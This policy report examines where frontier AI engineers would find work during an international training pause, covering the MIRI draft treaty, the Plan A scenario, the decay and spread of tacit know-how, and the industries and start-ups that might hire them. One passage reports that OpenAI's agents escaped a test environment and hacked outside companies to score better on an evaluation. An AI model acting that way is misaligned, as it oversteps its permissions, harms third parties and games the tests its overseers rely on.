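# Where Frontier AI Engineers Would Go During an International Training Pause

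## What would a training pause stop, and who would lose their work?

In a training pause, several states agree to halt frontier training, meaning the training of general-purpose AI models at or near the largest scale yet reached. Some proposals would also limit research. No states have agreed to a pause, but draft agreements exist, and in 2026 some of the companies that a pause would bind began asking governments to prepare for one. Under a pause, several thousand researchers and engineers would lose the work they are best at. Plenty of employers would still want their skills: firms doing work that the pause allowed, defense agencies, states outside the agreement (non-party states), and perhaps covert programs, meaning prohibited AI development that a state or company hides from the other parties.

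### Frontier training as a job

A large AI model consists of hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, software shows the model trillions of fragments of text, repeatedly measuring how badly it predicted what came next and adjusting the parameters to improve its predictions slightly. The computation runs on thousands of connected accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs and TPUs. Much of the post-training that follows is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

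A single training run needs several kinds of workers. Pretraining researchers choose the model's design and settings, mostly by running small experiments and judging which results will hold at a much larger scale. Reinforcement learning researchers build the tasks and graders, and try to stop the model from gaming them. Data teams collect, filter and generate the training material. Low-level programmers write the code that runs on each chip and split the model across thousands of them. Cluster operators keep the system running when parts fail. Evaluators test what the model can do and whether it is dangerous. A pause would hurt some of these workers much more than others.

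### What the MIRI draft would stop

Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, have written a full treaty text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China.

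The limits depend on how much arithmetic a training run uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Parties would ban any run above 10^24 FLOP, the "Strict Threshold". For runs between 10^22 FLOP, the "Monitored Threshold", and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to report the run in advance, open the code and data to review, use only techniques from an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on the site. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone could train freely. Sixteen Nvidia H100 accelerators, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the upper one. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would have covered it.

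A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP limits further training of existing models. This cap matters a great deal for jobs because without it, a company could stop pretraining and move everybody to reinforcement learning on last year's model. Under the cap, the company could still sell access to that model but could not retrain it on any large scale.

Scher and colleagues would also limit research. Their restricted category includes better methods for training general-purpose systems, training methods that work across scattered clusters, and the design and fabrication of better AI chips. A technical body would classify each activity as either controlled research, which states would monitor, or banned research. They would restrict research because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling, by about threefold a year according to an estimate they cite. At that rate, in a little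 over four years a run at the Monitored Threshold would produce a system as capable as a run at the Strict Threshold would today, and the pause would have lost its effect without anyone breaking a compute limit.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites earlier work which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop. The MIRI draft lets people keep up to sixteen H100s outside monitored facilities. Idled engineers could therefore do some of this research on unmonitored hardware, although testing whether an idea still works at scale takes far more chips.

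A lot of AI work would continue. Companies could keep running existing models, and research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, medical diagnostics, climate modeling or robots for particular tasks, would stay legal. The technical body could also make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above the Strict Threshold. The draft doesn't list occupations, but its articles imply roughly the following.

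| Job | What would stop | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Runs above 10^24 FLOP; new designs for stronger general-purpose models | Smaller runs with approved techniques; narrow scientific and medical models |
| Reinforcement learning | Large-scale retraining of existing models; better general-purpose methods | Small retraining runs; robots and tools for particular tasks |
| Data | New data methods for stronger general-purpose models | Data for narrow applications |
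| Chip-level code | Methods for decentralized training; large savings in training compute | Upkeep of the code that serves existing models |
| Cluster operation | Clusters for frontier training | Monitored data centers that run existing models |
| Evaluation | Tests of new frontier models, since none would appear | Safety evaluations; tests of the medium-sized models that inspectors allow |

A pause might barely change a cluster operator's work, but a pretraining researcher would lose the core of the job, which is inventing training recipes, because even a legal medium-sized run would have to follow an approved recipe.

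The work in the right-hand column is also less secure than it looks. Scher and colleagues say a research ban would have to cover algorithms for running finished models, which is close to a good deal of ordinary engineering. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could also change what is banned overnight, and the change could last thirty days before the American and Chinese members of the governing council had to approve it. Someone choosing a new job in the first year of a pause couldn't be sure it would still be legal a year later.

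### A slowdown that keeps the engineers at work

Far more of these people would keep their jobs under *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario subtitled "Plan A" from the AI Futures Project, a team of forecasters led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the American and Chinese governments intervene.

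Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that existing companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training models. They would do so in data centers that both governments monitor, under a ceiling on capability that both governments raise together. The governments would stop raising the ceiling only in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the most gifted humans. Axios' *First look* (2026) therefore described the scenario more accurately than Semafor did. Axios reported a "verified slowdown" in which several companies in several countries scale up slowly, while Semafor reported a temporary pause of frontier research.

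Alexander's main worry about going slower is that the deal would fall apart, as arms-control deals tend to. The Iran nuclear agreement, for example, barely lasted two years. He also reports the group's estimate that about 1.5% of existing chips would escape a search, enough for a covert program to become dangerous after somewhat more than a decade. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a university's hardware would eventually be enough for dangerous training.

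Plan A would mostly change the engineers' working conditions. Their bigger problem in the scenario comes later, when AI can do most white-collar jobs, presumably including theirs. Plan A would also require laboratories to make their ideas public, which is nearly the opposite of the MIRI draft's approach. In an online discussion with the AI Futures Project, one critic objected that open research might produce a far more efficient learning algorithm and make it available to everyone. A member of the group answered that the scenario's fuller stop, "Plan S", was a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A. Large numbers of idled engineers would be a much bigger problem under agreements like Plan S or the MIRI draft than under Plan A.

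### How many people

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 names on the contributor lists of six models: 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Llama 3, 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, and between 168 and 199 each for the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. The rest, nearly half of the total, is a guess to cover companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which publish too little to count. Each list covers only one model, so it leaves out colleagues on other projects, and it can include people who helped briefly. The estimate is still adequate as an order of magnitude for the number of engineers a pause would idle.

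David Luan, the head of Amazon's AGI research lab, gave a much smaller number in a 2025 interview quoted by Scher and colleagues. Asked how many people he would trust to develop a frontier model with an enormous computing budget, he said "sub-150". This is one manager's opinion of how many people could lead such a project, and each of them would still need a team. It is weak evidence of how many people would lose their jobs.

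Scher's 2026 range of thousands to tens of thousands covers a different group: people who could contribute to frontier research and might therefore need monitoring, including many who have never worked at a leading company. The MIRI draft would have states monitor the employment of former frontier researchers. Looser definitions give far larger numbers. Scher and colleagues mention about 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences and around a million employees of chip companies.

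Most of them would obey the law. Scher guesses, informally, that criminal penalties would cut the total effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Applied crudely to 5,000 people, that leaves the equivalent of 50 to 500 still doing the research, a range that includes Luan's 150. But they might not be the right 150, and they might never work in the same building.

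These counts may matter less as AI takes over the work. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, and that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A covert program with a copy of such a system would need to recruit fewer people.

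### Why the question is live

Along with its disclosure, Anthropic proposed "a global coordination mechanism" that could slow or even pause AI development, loosely modeled on the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. All the leading laboratories would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he did not think Anthropic's call was genuine.

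On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score better on an evaluation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Kahn (2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks.

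A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In a press release titled *STATEMENT* (2026), Congressman Josh Gottheimer put the number of signers above 1,300 by August 4. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they asked Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, should that become necessary. They did not ask anyone to stop, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. Still, many of the people a pause would idle have now signed a statement that one might be needed, and any estimate of how many would help a covert program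 should take that into account.

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (the effort to make models behave as their developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (the running of finished models) to alignment and related projects. This is the closest thing so far to a real case of redeployment, and it shows that frontier engineers can switch to safety work at short notice. Because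 they kept their employer and could expect frontier training to resume within weeks, the case shows little about dispersal, the breakup of frontier teams as members leave for other employers, fields or countries.

### Decay and proliferation

The engineers' know-how is the practical skill that people and teams hold and that documents and code do not fully record. During a pause, some of it would fade through disuse, departures and the breakup of teams, a process called know-how decay. Some would move elsewhere, which is called proliferation when it gives frontier training ability to actors that the pause is supposed to keep from having it.

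The decay of engineers' skills partly helps a pause. Breakout time, the time from a decision to break the agreement to a finished prohibited system, depends on chips and on people. Scher and colleagues would leave the chips in place under monitoring, and they concede that a state that broke the agreement might then move quickly. They think the same state might need a decade or more if the world had scrapped its chips and chip factories. If the chips remain, a team's lack of practice is one of the few things that would slow a violator down. But inspectors also need colleagues who can read training code and recognize a forbidden method, and if development is ever to resume safely, some people must still know how to do it.

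Proliferation has no such upside. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States and China stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest actor would catch up with them in a couple of years. Experienced engineers could help it catch up sooner. The MIRI draft would forbid parties to assist banned research anywhere, but an engineer could still take a job abroad.

A measure that discourages engineers from moving abroad can easily make it easier to restart frontier training at home, and the reverse is also true. If a government pays a frontier laboratory to stay together and do permitted work, its members have less reason to leave for a non-party state. But they also stay in practice as a team, close to their old cluster, so a government that changed its mind could restart frontier training quickly. If the government instead lets the laboratory break up, the team's shared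 skill begins to fade, but its members all look for work when their knowledge is freshest, and some of the offers will come from abroad. How dangerous that is depends on how fast the skill fades and how much of it one person can take with them.

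## What do engineers and teams know that files do not record?

Part of a frontier laboratory's knowledge is stored in its training code, the settings and logs of past runs, internal reports, prepared data and finished models. These files stay behind when people leave, unless somebody steals them. They don't degrade over time or when the team breaks up.

An engineer who leaves takes two kinds of knowledge with her. The first is secret information that she could write on a single page, for example that one way of mixing the training data worked and that two others, which had looked better in small tests, failed. The second is individual skill. If the model's error suddenly jumps three weeks into a run, someone has to decide whether to wait, return to a saved copy and skip some data, or look for a faulty chip, while the bill for thousands of accelerators grows. People who have been through this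 several times decide better, but they can't fully explain how.

Team skill belongs to a group. It includes knowing whom to ask about a network fault, sharing habits for launching a run and handing it over at the end of a shift, and arguing before every large run about which small-scale results to trust. This skill is lost when the team breaks up, even if each member stays as good as before, and it can survive a move only if enough members move together.

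The most valuable unrecorded knowledge may be the judgment of which small-scale results will hold at large scale. Practitioners report that many ideas that do well in small experiments do poorly at scale, according to Scher, who also cites research showing that several of the most important algorithmic advances help by different amounts at small and large scale. Every large run is therefore partly a bet, and only large runs, which a pause would stop, show whether the people making these bets have good judgment.

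### The case of nuclear weapons design

Sociologists call unwritten knowledge tacit knowledge. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in a 1995 study of nuclear weapons design (also a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*) that people could lose a modern technology by losing the tacit knowledge behind it. They define explicit knowledge as whatever people can put into words or symbols, and so store and copy. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has written down and perhaps nobody could, like how to ride a bicycle. Widely copied explicit knowledge is permanent short of a catastrophe, but tacit knowledge decays without practice and dies out if nobody passes it on. If the world stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, engineers who still had all the drawings would in a sense have to reinvent the bomb.

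Their first piece of evidence is that the wartime physicists badly underestimated the job. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. That fall, the first plans for the Los Alamos laboratory had room for eighteen physicists and their assistants. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. Many of them worked on practical problems that nuclear physics did not address, such as casting high explosive without cracks or bubbles.

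MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s the designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines, but these were approximations, and designers considered a prediction within 25% of the measured explosive yield pretty good. They relied on judgment for the rest, which one designer tried and failed to capture in a classified textbook. A newcomer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained, and the whole country had only fifty to seventy good designers, a number not far from Luan's "sub-150" for frontier AI. The designers also exercised judgment collectively, with senior designers reviewing every proposal and letting few through to a test.

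One episode in the study closely resembles a training pause. In 1958 the United States stopped nuclear testing for three years. Veterans told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people began to believe their calculations, and that the younger ones really believed them once the old-timers had left. After testing resumed, an underground test showed that the designers had severely underestimated the effects of aging, which cast doubt on many weapons in the arsenal. Large training runs let AI researchers check their beliefs, as tests did for the weapons designers. After three years without one, researchers would probably be more confident than they should be about what works at scale. If a state broke the agreement at that point, its first large run might go wrong.

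Other countries' bomb programs give the argument weaker support. The Soviet Union had a detailed diagram and description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but nobody who had worked at Los Alamos joined its team. It took four years to build a bomb, compared with three for the American project. Britain had more than twenty Los Alamos veterans, who wrote a manual from memory, and it took five years. Britain should have been faster if the veterans' tacit knowledge was decisive, but it had fewer resources, and the times also include making the plutonium, so the comparison doesn't settle much. However, every foreign program's first test appears to have worked, which MacKenzie and Spinardi concede is evidence against a strong version of their view. Lack of tacit knowledge slowed these states but didn't stop them, although Libya never got a working plant out of the designs it bought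 from the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan.

The designers also had a motive to stress the importance of their own judgment, because a test ban threatened their work. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that even the minority of designers who favored a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge played a role.

They add three reservations of their own, all of which apply more strongly to AI. First, knowing that a task is possible makes it easier, and everybody knows that large models work. Second, skills can come from neighboring industries. People learn to handle plutonium in the nuclear power industry, and during a pause many people would still train medium-sized models and run large ones as part of permitted work. Third, a crude bomb might need much less skill than the refined weapons the interviewees had built. Similarly, a crude training recipe might be enough for a violator with enough accelerators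 to make up for its inefficiency.

AI also differs from nuclear weapons in that code and models can be copied exactly. Much of the tacit knowledge in bomb-making concerned physical parts that never came out quite the same twice. For each weapon system, designers at the Livermore laboratory judged 150 to 200 reports a month about parts with nicks and scratches. Moving code and models to a cluster with different chips takes real work, but nobody has to relearn how to manufacture them. So AI know-how is probably less tacit than bomb-making was, and a pause of a few years would erode it but come nowhere near erasing it. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside the unraveling of its materials and institutions. A pause that left the accelerators in place would do little to unravel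 AI's equivalents of those materials and institutions.

### What survives a change of employer

MacKenzie and Spinardi studied whole programs, so we have to look at occupations with better records to find out how much one person keeps after a move.

*Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg and Nanda, 2004) uses data from 1988 to 1996 on research analysts at investment banks, who study companies and advise investors on their shares. Star analysts who switched employers did worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years. This called into question the common belief, described by Groysberg (2011), that a star at Goldman Sachs could move to Morgan Stanley and carry on as before. The decline was steepest for stars who joined weaker firms and those who moved alone. For those who moved between equally capable firms, it lasted two years, according to the journal version of the paper.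 Stars who joined better firms or brought colleagues with them showed no significant decline.

Some of this decline might have happened wherever the analysts worked, because people become stars after unusually good years, which are partly luck. But the stars who moved with colleagues should then have declined too. A more serious objection is that perhaps only the strongest analysts can persuade a new employer to hire their whole team, in which case their own ability would be mistaken for an effect of the team.

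Frontier researchers probably depend on their employer more than analysts do, because nobody can practice large-scale training without a large cluster. Nearly every move during a pause would also be to a weaker firm, in the study's sense. Companies limited to permitted work couldn't run frontier training, most non-party states have far fewer accelerators, and a covert program would have to hide the ones it had. Judging by the analysts' record, an engineer who moved to such a place alone would do much worse than before, but a group that moved together might not. Eight resignations in one month from the same pretraining team should therefore worry inspectors more than eight from different companies.

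But the decline is relative to the star's own earlier performance. A laboratory that is years behind only needs its new recruit to be better than the people it already has, even if she is less effective than she was at OpenAI.

Cardiac surgeons make a cleaner comparison because, as Hiller notes in *The Surgeon Shuffle* (2024), they tend to operate at more than one hospital in the same year. Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, measured these surgeons' results by their patients' deaths. A surgeon's results at a hospital improved with the number of operations the surgeon had recently done there, while operations at other hospitals made no significant difference. Familiarity with the hospital may explain this, but some of the pattern could also arise if hospitals send more patients to surgeons who are already doing well there.

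The surgeons resemble cluster operators and chip-level programmers, who do similar work on the same system every week. The study suggests that if these people did permitted work at another company, they would stay in practice mainly at the tasks they did there. They could return to frontier training more out of practice than an employer would expect from their résumés. The comparison is much weaker for pretraining researchers, whose large runs are few and rarely alike.

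Both studies concern work that analysts and surgeons have to do well repeatedly, so they apply less to discoveries, since a research team has to find out only once that a method works. Fuchs's material and the published American history of the project gave the Soviet physicists the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel, though they still had to do the experiments. An engineer who remembers which ideas failed at scale could similarly save a new employer a lot of computation, and she could explain them in an afternoon, without her old team.

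Normally, such secrets lose their value quickly. Scher suggests that if the leading laboratories kept their methods secret, outsiders could still learn from the open-source community, perhaps with a lag of several months. If a pause held, the frontier would stay where it was, so what an engineer knew on her last day could still be close to the best available knowledge three years later, even if her skill at using it had faded.

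### How much still sits in people in late 2026

AI systems now do part of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most direct figures. In October the company's agents, AI models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The October rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves finished models. Monitoring a run overnight was until recently a good example of individual skill, but software now does much of it.

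A research project takes more than one task of a few hours. If an agent had an independent 46% chance of success at each step, it would complete five steps in a row about 2% of the time. The true rate would be higher because agents can try again, but somebody has to notice which step failed and decide whether the project was worth doing. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI maintains humans are still central to AI development, and that top researchers run up agent bills of as much as $23,000 a day. That money pays for computation, which a covert program would have trouble getting.

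METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic as a whole was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks reviewing the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The article also reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

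If the central figures are right, Anthropic without AI assistance would move at around 60% of its current speed, which is a large loss but still slightly faster than it used to be. However, METR measured how much AI helps experts. A doubling of their speed doesn't show what AI can do without them, which is the important question for a covert program.

Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to take out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If a few paragraphs in a public report could speed up a rival, then some of Anthropic's most valuable know-how can be written down, and any employee who has read it can take it with them when they leave.

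### When AI can do the research

Scher argues that most AI research needs both human experts and compute until AI models are good enough at it, after which "only compute is needed". A model keeps its skills without practice, and anyone with the files can copy it. A hundred copies of a model that could run a pretraining project would be more useful to a covert program than a hundred recruits, and would avoid the risk of recruits resigning or talking to an inspector.

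If Scher is right, proliferation would happen mainly through stolen models and hidden accelerators. Keeping engineers at home would do little good if a foreign intelligence service had copied the model that replaced them, and Scher doubts that company security would withstand a well-resourced state. He suggests restricting monitored chips to approved models and scanning what people ask those models to do. But running a model takes relatively few chips, so the scanning would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all of the relevant clusters. The decay of human skill would also delay a restart less, because a laboratory whose people had scattered could reopen with its old models and regain much of its working knowledge on the first day.

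The argument's weak point is that, as Scher notes, nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of compute limits frontier research. If the limit is severe, a thousand automated researchers on a hidden cluster would spend most of their time waiting for experiments, and it would help them greatly to know in advance which experiments not to run. That knowledge could come from a model trained on a laboratory's internal records, but in 2026 it could just as well come from a person who worked there.

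How much dispersal matters therefore depends heavily on when a pause begins. A pause that worked would hold AI's research ability near its level on the day of signing. If states had signed in late 2026, the available models could have done about half of the short tasks and would have needed experts to direct the rest. The engineers' whereabouts would then have mattered for as long as the agreement held. If states sign only after models can run the whole project, the engineers will matter much less, and the inspectors' hardest job will be finding the chips and the copies.

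## Which permitted industries and start-ups could employ them?

Many idled engineers wouldn't have to change employers. The MIRI draft would let AI companies keep selling their existing models, which is already a large business. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third. The investment research firm Sacra took these figures from the company's S-1, the form American companies file before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the company had $131 billion on hand.

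If each of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees cost $1 million a year in cash, the payroll would be $5.3 billion, or about four weeks of third-quarter revenue, so the company could afford to keep everyone for years. The $1 million figure is probably too high because many employees are not researchers.

Anthropic's computing bills are a much bigger problem. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, or ten years of revenue at October's rate. The company made these commitments expecting rapid growth, and a pause would leave it paying for accelerators it could no longer use for frontier training. Dismissing engineers would save very little by comparison. Managers under pressure from shareholders might do it anyway, but there would be a strong financial case for keeping a team that could restart frontier training when the pause ended.

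Mowshowitz also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. A pause would close that route to rivals in other party states too. Existing models would stay competitive for much longer than they do now, so a company could survive by selling only those, though investors who had paid for growth would be unhappy.

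The permitted work would suit some people better than others. With little retraining, chip-level programmers and cluster operators could move to model serving, which means running finished models for customers. Reinforcement learning researchers could build tests and tools for particular customers. Pretraining researchers could move to safety work, as some did when Anthropic reassigned more than 100 technical employees in November, but that would use only part of what they know. Staying at the same company would preserve a team's working relationships and its familiarity with the cluster. It would do much less to preserve the judgment that comes from large training runs, because those runs would have stopped.

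### Cloud companies and advertising

Most of the world's AI chips don't belong to the famous AI laboratories. *Hyperscalers control most compute*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million Nvidia H100s, out of about 16 million operating worldwide. Google DeepMind probably used slightly under half of Google's total. The other chips at Google and Meta did work such as serving cloud customers, ranking posts and choosing advertisements, and much of that could continue during a pause.

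The owners also forecast a total of $720–740 billion in capital spending for 2026 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*): $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. Hiring all 5,000 technical staff of the top AI companies at $1 million each would cost $5 billion a year, or about 0.7% of that total. These companies could easily afford the engineers, but would hire them only if they had useful work for them to do.

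Model serving would be the most obvious work for them, since every efficiency gain saves money across a very large number of machines. But a research ban would also cover some of this engineering, so the most valuable improvements might need permission.

Advertising and recommendation systems are a better match for people who like training models. These systems predict what users will click on or watch, and their owners have to keep retraining them because users and products change. The work involves enormous data sets, training jobs spread over many chips, and constant experiments to see whether changes that help small models also help big ones. Large retraining runs would still have to fit under the compute limits, but an engineer would probably lose less skill doing this work during a pause than working on customer support tools.

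Many of the engineers already work for these companies. Google and Meta account for 63% of the names on the contributor lists that Scher and colleagues counted, although that share is too high because the lists leave out Anthropic and xAI. Still, a large fraction of the idled engineers could transfer internally to cloud or advertising work without a job interview.

Timing is the weak point in this. A pause would upset the plans behind the companies' capital spending, which was already making investors nervous. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that fears about the spending helped wipe $1 trillion from the Nasdaq 100 stock index in October. If the same companies responded to a pause by canceling data centers and freezing recruitment, the engineers would be looking for work when it was hardest to find.

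### Trading, driving, drugs and weather

The other industries that use accelerators are smaller. Everyone except the five big owners held 29% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That is equivalent to about 5.8 million H100s, out of the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI estimates had been sold by then. The 29% also includes chips owned by AI developers, smaller cloud companies, Chinese companies and governments, so trading firms, carmakers, drug companies and weather centers must own a fairly small part of the total, though they can rent more.

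Quantitative trading firms, which use statistical models to buy and sell securities, are the most likely of these to match frontier pay. They want people who can write fast code and find faint patterns in data without mistaking noise for signal. But they need strong teams much more than large ones, so each firm would probably hire only a handful of engineers. They would also have strong commercial reasons to hide what their computing clusters were doing, which would make them hard to inspect.

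Autonomous driving and robotics would suit reinforcement learning researchers, who already build simulated tasks and graders. They would also suit data teams, who could collect records of driving or of robots handling objects instead of text. Self-driving might get an exemption from the ban on the largest training runs, so engineers who most want to keep doing large runs might choose that field.

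Drug discovery needs model designers and data specialists, but they have to work with biologists and wait for laboratory results, which arrive much more slowly than the results of a training run. Scientists have sometimes left this kind of work for frontier AI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures with AI, left Google for Anthropic in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. If a pause removed the attraction of frontier models, some scientists like him might return.

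Weather forecasting and other scientific computing could use nearly every skill on the list, including keeping a very large machine running without interruption. Many of the employers are public bodies and universities, which can't pay nearly as much as a frontier laboratory but could still recruit people who no longer care about salary.

Consulting firms could also employ them. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) asks whether such firms, some of which employ hundreds of thousands of people, could supply staff for AI safety work. It assumes that few organizations outside the frontier laboratories and some academic groups can do difficult alignment and evaluation work at production speed. If that is right, a consultancy that hired twenty idled evaluators could assign them to many clients without comparable staff.

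### Start-ups that people leave

Former laboratory staff have had no trouble raising money for their own companies, but they have found it harder to keep their colleagues. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, raised about $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in July 2025, at a valuation of about $12 billion. In January 2026 two of its cofounders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI along with Sam Schoenholz, another member of the founding team. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that Andrew Tulloch, also considered a cofounder, had already left for Meta. Later in the year Lilian Weng became the fourth cofounder to leave within twelve months, and Axios cites a report that she too was rejoining OpenAI. Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever,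 lost its cofounder Daniel Gross to Meta.

Kahn and Goldman give three probable reasons for the departures. New laboratories can't offer many people the high six-figure and seven-figure cash packages that established companies pay, and their shares are riskier and harder to sell. They also struggle to get enough chips, and some have no clear product. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines staff told Kahn and Goldman that people left mostly for money, while Axios gives more weight to computing power, influence and the freedom to choose a technical approach.

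During a pause, OpenAI could no longer recruit researchers by promising them a frontier training run, and its shares might be less attractive. A start-up with a modest, legal product could then keep its staff more easily than Thinking Machines did. Thinking Machines' only product as of January 2026, a tool called Tinker, helped customers fine-tune open models (retrain them slightly for a particular purpose). Small fine-tuning jobs would stay under the MIRI draft's cap on further training. Researchers' past returns to the big laboratories are therefore a poor guide to how long permitted start-ups would last in a pause. They are better evidence of what the most sought-after researchers want, and a covert program with a large cluster could offer some of it.

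Recruiting also spreads know-how before anyone signs a contract. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and Apple is suing the company. Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates. A court may reject the claim, but the alleged method would work just as well for a foreign recruiter interviewing idled engineers, even if the recruiter hired none of them.

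### Drift toward restricted research

A start-up that trains models just under a compute limit has a commercial reason to do research that the agreement restricts. For example, a company that makes software for warehouse robots might make its model more general because customers want the robots to handle new objects without new training. To spend less on chips, its engineers might also look for a training method that reaches the same quality with less computation. That method may work for language models too, which would make it restricted research, even though neither decision looks like a violation.

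One large discovery of this kind would matter more than years of small ones. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the model design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. With another improvement of that size, a run at the draft's upper limit of 10^24 FLOP would achieve as much as a run of about 7 × 10^24 FLOP does today. That is more than the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model of early 2025.

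Inspectors might notice a new method in a monitored run, but a start-up could develop one in runs too small to need permission. Scher and colleagues suggest placing auditors from the United States and China inside risky organizations, including former AI research companies, and setting up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. Placing auditors would work well at half a dozen large companies but would be much harder at a hundred firms of ten people each. The reporting channel would depend on founders being willing to disclose what may be their company's most valuable discovery.

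An agreement could therefore make its own inspections harder by encouraging engineers to start companies. A government that wanted to limit drift would do better to favor jobs in large firms, or in narrow fields where a more general model brings no extra profit.

### Engineers who wouldn't need a job

Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026. At the offer price, its employees held an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each (Fore 2026, *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*). The average is misleading because early employees hold so much of the stock. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron 2026) cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million and 600 had more than $100 million. Since 2,800 is just over half of the workforce, the median employee would have had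 about $10 million.

Most of this was still on paper. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company announced its 2026 earnings. A pause would presumably hurt the share price. An employee with $10 million in stock who sold a tenth of it before the rest lost 80% of its value would have $2.8 million before tax. The loss would be painful, but it would not force her to accept the first job she was offered.

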